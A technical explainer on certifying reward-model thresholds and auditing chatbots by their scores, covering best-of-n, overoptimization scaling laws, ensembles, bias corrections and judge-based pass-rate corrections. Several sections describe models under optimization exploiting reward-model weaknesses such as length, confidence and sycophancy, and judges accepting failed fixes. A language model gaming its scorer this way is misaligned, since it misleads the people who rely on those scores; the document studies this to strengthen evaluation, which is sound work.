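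The scorers had also lost most of their ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The median selective error was 94% of the error from accepting every answer, compared with 45% in the example above. For instance, OLMo-3-7B got 63% of the logic puzzles wrong, and 62% of the answers that passed one of its thresholds were wrong, against a target of 34%.

These classifiers were trained on at most a few hundred solutions, all to one type of problem. A reward model trained on a broad set of comparisons may transfer better, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's cutoffs did between two sets of general requests, although the error rose there too.

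### Trying again until a response passes

A gate that rejects many responses leaves users without an answer, and the obvious remedy is to generate another response. Doing so can raise the selective error even if the prompts, language model and reward model stay the same.

Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with 90% good responses, and half are hard, with 10% good responses. On both kinds, the threshold accepts 80% of good responses and 10% of bad ones. On easy prompts, 72% of all responses are good and pass, while 1% are bad and pass. On hard prompts, 8% are good and pass, while 9% are bad and pass.

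| Tries allowed per prompt | Prompts answered | Share of answers that go to hard prompts | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 19% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 62% | 25% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 17.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% | 27.2% |

An accepted answer to a hard prompt has a 53% chance of being bad, however many tries it took. With a single try, the gate rejects most responses to hard prompts, but with unlimited tries, every hard prompt eventually gets an answer that passes. A certificate based on single responses would therefore be correct only for the first row.

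Selecting from a limited number of responses can do only limited damage. If a system generates n responses and returns one of them by any rule, no outcome becomes more than n times as likely as with a single response. This is because the system can return only a response it generated, and n attempts make generating it at most n times as likely. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) uses this inequality for a different purpose.

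This applies to the outcome "bad and above the threshold". In the example, 5% of single responses are bad and pass, so with two tries the figure can be at most 10%, and it is actually 8.9%. Extra tries never reduce the number of prompts with a passing response, so the selective error can also grow at most n-fold. With 32 tries, an error of 0.1% can therefore rise to at most 3.2%, but an error of 10% could in principle rise to 100%.

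### How best-of-n changes the accepted responses

Best-of-n also makes several attempts, but it keeps the response with the highest score instead of the first that passes. Because it selects only by score, a selected response that scores 3 is as likely to be good as any other response to the same prompt that scores 3. If higher scores always meant better responses, best-of-n could only lower the error on each prompt.

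The overall selective error can still rise in two ways. First, more of the accepted responses may come from hard prompts, because the highest-scoring of many responses nearly always passes the threshold, even when all of them are bad. Second, responses with the very highest scores may be worse than those with moderately high scores.

Reinforcement learning can make a fixed threshold even less reliable because it changes the language model. The trained model may write responses that the original model almost never wrote, so a score of 3 may no longer indicate the same quality, even on the same prompt.

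### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a developer optimizes harder for a high score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model to train and validate proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model for each proxy's score, with either best-of-n or PPO.

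As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which says how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or 2.5 for n = 32 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the average gold score:

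Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The starting model's average gold score is zero. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the gain turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α / (2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, where n is about 150. The score returns to zero at d = 4, where n is about 24 million.

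Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization, and more training data also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount. Penalizing drift from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

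They also found evidence that the same proxy score can correspond to different gold scores, depending on the optimization method. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. A developer therefore could not infer the average gold score from the average proxy score alone.

### Rare, large errors

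Whether the highest scores indicate the best responses depends on how the score's errors are distributed. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response with score s is then

average quality + (s − average score) · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

If quality and error have equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average has an expected quality 2 points above average. The score overstates the difference, but a higher score always means higher expected quality. The same is approximately true if the error isn't normal but stays within narrow limits. Under these assumptions, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rises. It did fall in the experiments, so at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

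A few large errors are enough to change the result. In the table, quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error also has a standard deviation of 1, except in the last column, where it is 10 for 1% of responses.

| Score | Expected quality, all errors ordinary | Expected quality, 1% of errors large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.34 |
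| 8 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 2, only about 5% of the single responses that pass have a large error. But the best of 1,000 responses scores above 6 in 94% of cases. An ordinary error is so unlikely to produce a score of 6 that a response with that score almost certainly has a large error, and its quality is close to average. It easily passes the threshold of 2, and raising the threshold to 6 would make things worse because almost all the responses that pass would then have large errors.

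These errors would barely show up in ordinary tests. Large errors on 1% of responses reduce pairwise accuracy only from 75.0% to 74.6%, because about 98% of randomly drawn pairs contain no such error. To find them, a developer would need to score a very large number of responses and label the highest-scoring ones.

In real reward models, the large errors can be systematic. Gao and colleagues think the decline in their experiments happened mainly because optimization moved the responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

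A constant offset in the reward model's scores doesn't reduce true quality under best-of-n selection, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, and neither do offsets that differ only between prompts, because neither kind changes which response is selected. The paper also reports a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that more selection can steadily improve true quality, improve it and then reduce it, reduce it from the start, or reduce it and then improve it, depending on the conditions.

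### What later experiments added

Overoptimization also occurs with other training methods and other kinds of score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgements to estimate true quality.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards from rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. During training on medical questions, the language model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while its training score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

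*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that language models did better when trained with larger generative reward models, even when the reward model was larger than the language model. Partly trained reward models sometimes gave better results than fully trained ones.

How far can a developer optimize before the score becomes useless? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the limit to the number of comparisons in the training data. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a share p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in average quality is at most

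σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The second term in the minimum comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the developer can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normal draws is about σ · √(2 log N) above average.

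K should therefore grow with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify a KL divergence 2.3 higher, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many responses. In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

The theory leaves out generalization, but a real reward model learns something about responses that resemble those in its training data. The law also describes only average quality, so a developer could stop optimizing at exactly the right point and still have too many bad responses above the threshold.

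### A certificate under best-of-32

Balaji tested whether a certified threshold still holds under best-of-n selection, again with correctness classifiers. Two language models wrote at least 32 solutions per problem, one for 149 mathematics problems and the other for 243. Balaji set a threshold using single solutions to half of the problems, then applied it to the highest-scoring of n solutions to each problem in the other half, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. The "confidence" scorer uses the language model's token probabilities, and the "probe" uses its hidden states. The target error was 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B.

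| Language model and scorer | Splits with a certificate | Error ÷ target, single solutions | Error ÷ target, best of 8 | Error ÷ target, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 14% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |

Both causes seem to contribute to the rising error. With the confidence scorer, the errors at n = 32 are about 20% and 11%, which match the two models' overall error rates on these problems. We would expect this if nearly every selected solution passed, so that the threshold no longer filtered anything. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, the error reached about 15%, well above the overall rate of 11%, and the accuracy of the selected solutions fell about 3 points from its peak at n = 2.

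The probe on Qwen3.5-4B is the exception. Selecting by its score reduced the overall error from 20% to 12%, so the threshold held. It was also the best scorer of the four when Balaji tested them on single solutions.

As in Balaji's simulations, the missing certificates make the problem hard to see. No case had an error above the target in more than 5.6% of its splits. The ratios in the table are also imprecise because there are few certificates.

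### Labelling the selected responses

The most direct remedy is to set the threshold on responses selected in the same way as later ones. For best-of-32, the developer generates 32 responses to each calibration prompt and labels only the one with the highest score. Calibration and later cases are then exchangeable again.

When Balaji recalibrated in this way for n = 32, the guarantee became valid again, but average coverage was 0.5% or less for three of the four combinations in the table. For the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, average coverage rose from 9% to 22%. Selection removes much of the information in a score, because once every response has a high score, the remaining differences are less informative about which ones are good.

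The developer also has to repeat the labelling whenever the selection rule changes, including when n changes. After reinforcement learning, the labelled responses must come from the final language model, because earlier versions produce different responses.

Another option is to retrain the reward model during optimization. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh feedback, would add β · d · log k to the final gold score if α and β stay constant. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimization but that its benefits diminish.

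### Using more than one reward model

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the lowest. If two models each make large errors on 1% of responses, and the errors are independent, both make a large error on only 0.01%. The lower of the two scores is therefore far less likely to be inflated than either model's score alone.

In practice, reward models' errors are not independent, because the models often share a base model or training data. Two models that overrate long answers will both score the same long answer too high. According to Balaji's summary of earlier experiments, ensembles reduce overoptimization but do not remove it.

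An ensemble takes several times as much compute to run as a single model. Pairwise training also gives each model its own arbitrary offset on every prompt, so the lowest score may always come from the model with the lowest offset there. The ensemble then works like a single model on that prompt. The developer can avoid this by first putting the scores on a common scale, but that requires either quality labels or reference responses to each prompt.

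A held-out reward model serves a different purpose. The developer optimizes for the score of model A and applies the threshold to the score of model B, which has played no part in the optimization. How well this works depends on the correlation ρ between their errors. Suppose that quality and both errors are normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among responses to which A gives a score of a,

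average quality = a / 2 and average score from B = (1 + ρ) · a / 2

If A's score is 4, the average quality is 2. If the two models' errors are independent, B's average score is also 2, so B is accurate on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, B's average is 3, so B repeats half of A's overestimate. If the correlation is 1, B's average is 4, and B adds no information. Gao and colleagues mention substantial correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings.

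A held-out model is also hard to keep separate, because engineers who use B to choose between training runs are selecting on B's errors as well. B's threshold still needs quality labels, preferably on responses that A has already selected. Calibrating B this way should keep more coverage than recalibrating A, since selection by A removes less of the information in B's score, but Balaji's experiments did not include it.

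### Corrections that move the bias elsewhere

When optimization exploits a known weakness in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, developers often correct the score for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the language model may then exploit a different weakness.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and an ordinary preference reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the response, and ran the training four times each with λ at 0, 4 and 8. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the trained model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice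 questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so it shows that such a shift can happen but not how often it does.

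Ordinary tests cannot rule out this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases with identical test data, including the scores before and after the correction and the true quality of every response. The cases differ only in the language model that the developer starts from. After optimization, the correction works in the first case. In the second it improves quality but also strengthens another bias, in the third it strengthens another bias without improving quality, and in the fourth it makes quality worse. Any measure that uses only the test data, such as pairwise accuracy, must give the same result in all four cases.

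They also retested two published length corrections using best-of-n with five reward models. One nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length across all responses to a set of general prompts, reducing its average size from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five reward models ended up favoring shorter answers. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias, whether that had favored longer or shorter answers. The other correction did better and still improved quality for four of the five reward models.

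Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published studies of such corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted to another bias. They recommend optimizing with both the original and the corrected score, starting from at least two different language models, and then measuring quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This procedure can detect a shift only if the new bias is among those measured.

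A correction also changes what the threshold means. With λ at 4, the correction takes 8 points from a 200-token response and 2 from a 50-token one, so a cutoff set for the original scores no longer applies. To set a new one, the developer can have annotators label the quality of the optimized model's responses, then count the bad ones that score above a candidate threshold. This works even if the developer doesn't know which bias the model now exploits, provided the annotators don't share that bias.

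## Auditing a whole system by its scores

An auditor can also use a threshold to judge a whole chatbot. The auditor collects the chatbot's responses to a set of prompts, scores them with a reward model, and certifies the chatbot if enough of them reach the threshold. The minimum share is the pass mark. This procedure can certify the worse of two systems and reject the better one:

| | System A | System B |
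|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 70% | 60% |
| Good responses accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Bad responses accepted | 20% | 40% |
| Pass rate | 69% | 73% |

With a pass mark of 70%, only System B passes, although 40% of its responses are bad, compared with 30% of A's. Scoring more responses would not correct this ranking. With 10,000 per system, each pass rate has a margin of error of only about 0.9 points, so the auditor would be very confident, and wrong, that B is better.

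Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a formula that shows how this happens. Let g be a system's share of good responses, a the share of its good responses that the scorer accepts, and b the share of its bad ones. Then

pass rate of B − pass rate of A = (a_A − b_A) · (g_B − g_A) + (a_B − a_A) · g_B + (b_B − b_A) · (1 − g_B)

The first term is −7 points. If the scorer had the same acceptance rates for both systems, this term would be the whole difference, and A's real lead of 10 points would shrink to 7 but not reverse. The other two terms favor B by 3 and 8 points, which puts A 4 points behind. When two systems are close in quality, the first term is small, so even slightly unequal acceptance rates can reverse the order.

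### Why acceptance rates differ between systems

If a reward model overrates long answers, more bad responses will pass the threshold when a system writes at length. A confident style can have the same effect. Reward models also slightly favor the writing of the model they were built from, so more of that model's bad responses may pass. A system trained to raise a reward model's score may learn to write the kind of bad response that this reward model overrates.

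Li measured such differences using prompted judges rather than reward models. The main experiment compared 20 pairs of coding agents, mostly successive versions, on 250 software problems where automated tests check whether a fix works. Three judges assessed each pair, and Li detected an effect of unequal acceptance rates in 32 of the 60 comparisons. In eight cases, the judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the test results could not establish. The judges still ranked the agents fairly well overall, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79.

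The judges also accepted more failed fixes from more capable agents, perhaps because a strong agent's failures look more like successes. This pattern would tend to exaggerate a real improvement, whereas in the example with A and B the scorer is more lenient towards the worse system. Li also found that one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalized a procedural habit that didn't affect whether the task succeeded.

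Li tested whether the message a coding agent ends with, describing what it has done, persuades the judges to accept failed fixes. Showing them this message in a random selection of cases had no detectable effect on how often they accepted failures.

### Correcting the pass rate

If the auditor knows a system's acceptance rates, the pass rate reveals its share of good responses. The pass rate equals a · g + b · (1 − g), and solving for g gives

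g = (pass rate − b) / (a − b)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for prompted judges. It restores the right order in the example:

System A: (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70

System B: (0.73 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60

The auditor has to estimate a and b from labelled responses. If people label 200 of B's responses, about 80 will be bad. An acceptance rate of 40% estimated from those 80 has a margin of error of about 11 points. If the sample gave 30%, the corrected share of good responses would be 66% instead of 60%. Such errors grow as the difference between a and b shrinks, because the formula divides by that difference.

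The formula can also return impossible values, since the measured pass rate doesn't have to lie between the estimates of b and a. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied a version of the correction to the accuracy of prompted judges, and 30 of the 35 corrected values were above 100%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's error rates for a film catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalog fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't recover any of them, because it works by scaling up the defects the judge reports.

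### Borrowed error rates

Labels are expensive, so an auditor might measure the acceptance rates once and reuse them for every system. If the auditor applies A's rates to B, the estimate for B is (0.73 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 76%. B's raw pass rate of 73% was 13 points too high, and this correction increases the error to 16 points. It also widens B's apparent lead over A from 4 points to 6.

The correction restores real differences to their full size, but it also enlarges the effect of unequal acceptance rates by dividing it by a − b. In Li's coding experiment, reusing the previous version's error rates raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

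*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure on exam questions from multiple subjects. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of two prompted judges instead placed Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates widened the gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result looked statistically significant.

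Both judges were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. For one judge, a − b was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident error, but with that judge the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

An auditor could test whether two systems' acceptance rates are similar before sharing them, but passing the test doesn't show that sharing is safe. In mathematics, Fiedler found no clear difference between the rates for the two models, whose accuracy was almost equal. The correction with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero. The acceptance rates must therefore come from labelled responses by the system under audit. Detecting that sharing would be unsafe already requires most of those labels.

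### Prediction-powered inference

A second method measures only how far the pass rate overstates or understates quality. The auditor scores a large set of responses, has people label a random sample of them, and calculates

g = pass rate of all responses − (pass rate in the sample − share of good responses in the sample)

This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Suppose 146 of B's 200 labelled responses pass but only 120 are good. The pass rate overstates quality by 26 of 200, or 13 points, and subtracting this from B's 73% pass rate gives 60%. If 138 of A's labelled responses pass and 140 are good, the correction raises A's 69% pass rate by 1 point to 70%.

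A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the scores count:

g = share of good responses in the sample + λ · (pass rate of all responses − pass rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the estimate comes from the labels alone. The auditor chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless scorer gets a weight near zero.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also show that the best possible estimate replaces each verdict with the expected label given that verdict. For a reward model, this suggests converting each score into a calibrated probability that the response is good and averaging those probabilities, because counting passes discards the difference between a narrow pass and a clear one.

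The Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage over PPI. Lee, Zeng and their coauthors show that it stays accurate when the labelled sample and the audited set contain different shares of good responses, as long as the acceptance rates for good and bad responses are the same in both. Suppose the auditor labels only B's answers to easy prompts, of which 80% are good. About 84% of them would pass, so PPI would subtract only 4 points and estimate 69% instead of 60%, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate would still be 60%. But acceptance rates often differ between easy and hard prompts. An auditor who can choose which responses to label can avoid the problem by drawing them at random from the audited set.

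### Is the scorer worth using?

The auditor could also ignore the scores, label a random sample and report the share that is good. This needs no assumption about the reward model and can't favor either system's style, provided the labels are sound. The reward model is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise for the same number of labels.

The formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper give these margins of error for 200 labels per system and an unlimited number of scored responses, at 95% confidence:

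| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 6.4 points | 6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.6 points | 8.9 points |
| PPI | 5.0 points | 5.8 points |
| PPI++ | 4.6 points | 5.4 points |

An auditor using Rogan–Gladen would do better to discard the scores. With PPI++, 200 labels are as informative as about 385 labels used without scores for A and 317 for B. This saves labeling work, but the auditor still needs hundreds of labels per system.

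Lee, Zeng and their coauthors give a formula for how accurate a scorer must be before Rogan–Gladen beats labels alone. A scorer that is equally accurate on good and bad responses must be at least 85% accurate when half of the responses are good, and at least 93% accurate when 90% of them are. A scorer therefore has to be more accurate to help with a good system, which is the kind people most want to certify. In the same paper, none of the seven prompted judges tested on votes from the public chatbot arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

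The saving can be even smaller when testing whether a new version beats the old one. Two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there is little real difference for the judge's verdicts to detect. Li found that, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, about as much as nine extra labels would.

### Choosing a pass mark

A pass mark of 70% sounds like a requirement that 70% of responses be good, but it means something different for every system. It is better to decide first what share of responses must be good and then work out the corresponding pass rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for failure rates measured by prompted judges. In terms of passes, if the required share is g*, the equivalent pass rate is

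a · g* + b · (1 − g*)

For a requirement of 65%, this gives a cutoff of 65.5% for System A and 75.8% for System B. A's pass rate of 69% is above its cutoff and B's 73% is below its own, so only A passes, which is the correct result.

The auditor also has to allow for sampling error, so Feng and colleagues add a margin that covers uncertainty in both the pass rate and the acceptance rates. With 10,000 scored responses, 200 of them labelled, and a 5% risk of wrongly certifying the system, A would need a pass rate of 69.6% and would narrowly fail. With 400 labels, the required pass rate falls to 68.5%, and A passes. Using the labels alone would give the same result in both cases. The 5% is approximate because the proof includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow.

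Pass rates also depend on how strict the scorer is. *BenGER* (2026) used prompted judges to grade solutions to German law problems against a fixed pass threshold. Every judge ranked the systems in the same order, but pass rates differed because lenient judges gave 6 to 18 points more than a panel of human reviewers. Adjusting each judge's scores by its average difference from the panel largely restored the pass rates. The human reviewers disagreed too, with the highest and lowest grades for the same solution typically about 24 points apart.

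Some marks have little evidence behind them. Shreyas KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes that nobody should deploy a prompted judge with a reliability below 0.65. The test takes a good response, makes a deliberately worse copy, and asks the judge to pick the better one, once in each order. Reliability is

R = (0.6 · accuracy + 0.4 · consistency) · (1 − 0.8 · |position bias|) · (1 − 0.7 · max(0, 2v − 1))

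Consistency is the share of pairs where the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Position bias is how much more often the good response wins when it comes first. The last factor penalizes judges that prefer padded answers. In that factor, v is the share of cases where the judge picks a copy of an answer made longer by repeating sentences.

KC describes the weights 0.8 and 0.7 as "designed to bring R below the 0.65 threshold" for clearly biased judges. Because the formula was built to make these judges fail, their failure is not evidence that 0.65 is the right threshold. This design could be reasonable if the weights were fitted to independent evidence of which judges cause harm in use, but the paper doesn't report any such evidence.

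KC tested one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages:

| Language | Accuracy | Consistency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.714 |
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | 0.700 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | 0.550 |

Swahili fails however the formula weighs accuracy against consistency, because both are low. The passes are less certain because with only ten original responses per language, the margin of error is at least about 0.05, so Arabic could easily be below the threshold. The penalty for preferring padded answers starts only when v exceeds 50%, and the highest value was 25%, so the penalty didn't affect any of the four results.

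The threshold for single responses can have just as little evidence behind it. Sarmah and colleagues list a method that calculates it from the average and spread of the scores and needs labels only to check it afterwards. If an auditor used the audited system's own scores for this, the threshold could fall when all the system's answers got worse.

These are researchers' proposals for setting thresholds and certifying systems. Sarmah and colleagues, who work at the asset manager BlackRock, adapt their procedure from financial risk management and a playbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like Feng and colleagues and KC, they do not certify a system by its scores on a preference reward model or show that a regulator accepts such scores.

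### What an audit report has to state

A pass rate means little to a reader who doesn't know how the auditor obtained it. For System A, a usable report might contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quality criterion | The answer solves the customer's problem and contains no false statement, in the judgement of two support workers |
| Scorer | Name and exact version of the reward model, with a threshold of 2 fixed before labelling |
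| Prompts | 10,000 questions drawn at random from one month of customer traffic, with one response each |
| Labelled sample | 400 of these responses, drawn at random: 280 good, of which 252 passed, and 120 bad, of which 24 passed |
| System quality | 69% pass; an estimated 70% are good (95% interval by PPI: 66% to 74%) |
| Error at the threshold | 24 of the 276 accepted responses are bad, or 8.7%; with 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 12% |
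| Optimization | The developer did not use this reward model to train the system, choose between versions or select responses |

Readers can use the counts in the labelled sample to recalculate the acceptance rates and see how many bad responses they are based on. Fiedler recommends reporting these rates with confidence intervals and stating which sources of randomness each interval covers. An interval that reflects only the 10,000 scored responses would be far too narrow. If the acceptance rates for good and bad responses are close together, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best result.

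The entry on optimization also helps readers judge how far to trust the labels. Li cites a 2025 finding by Wen and colleagues that training with human feedback can make people accept more of the trained model's wrong answers. An auditor's labellers who check answers as quickly as the people who supplied the training data may make the same mistakes.

If the developer did train the system against the reward model, the audit can still be valid, provided the labelled responses come from the final version. But if training has raised every response above the threshold, the scores add nothing. The pass rate is then 100%, the Rogan–Gladen formula divides zero by zero, and PPI returns the share of good responses among the 400 labelled ones, so the other 9,600 scores have no effect on the result.
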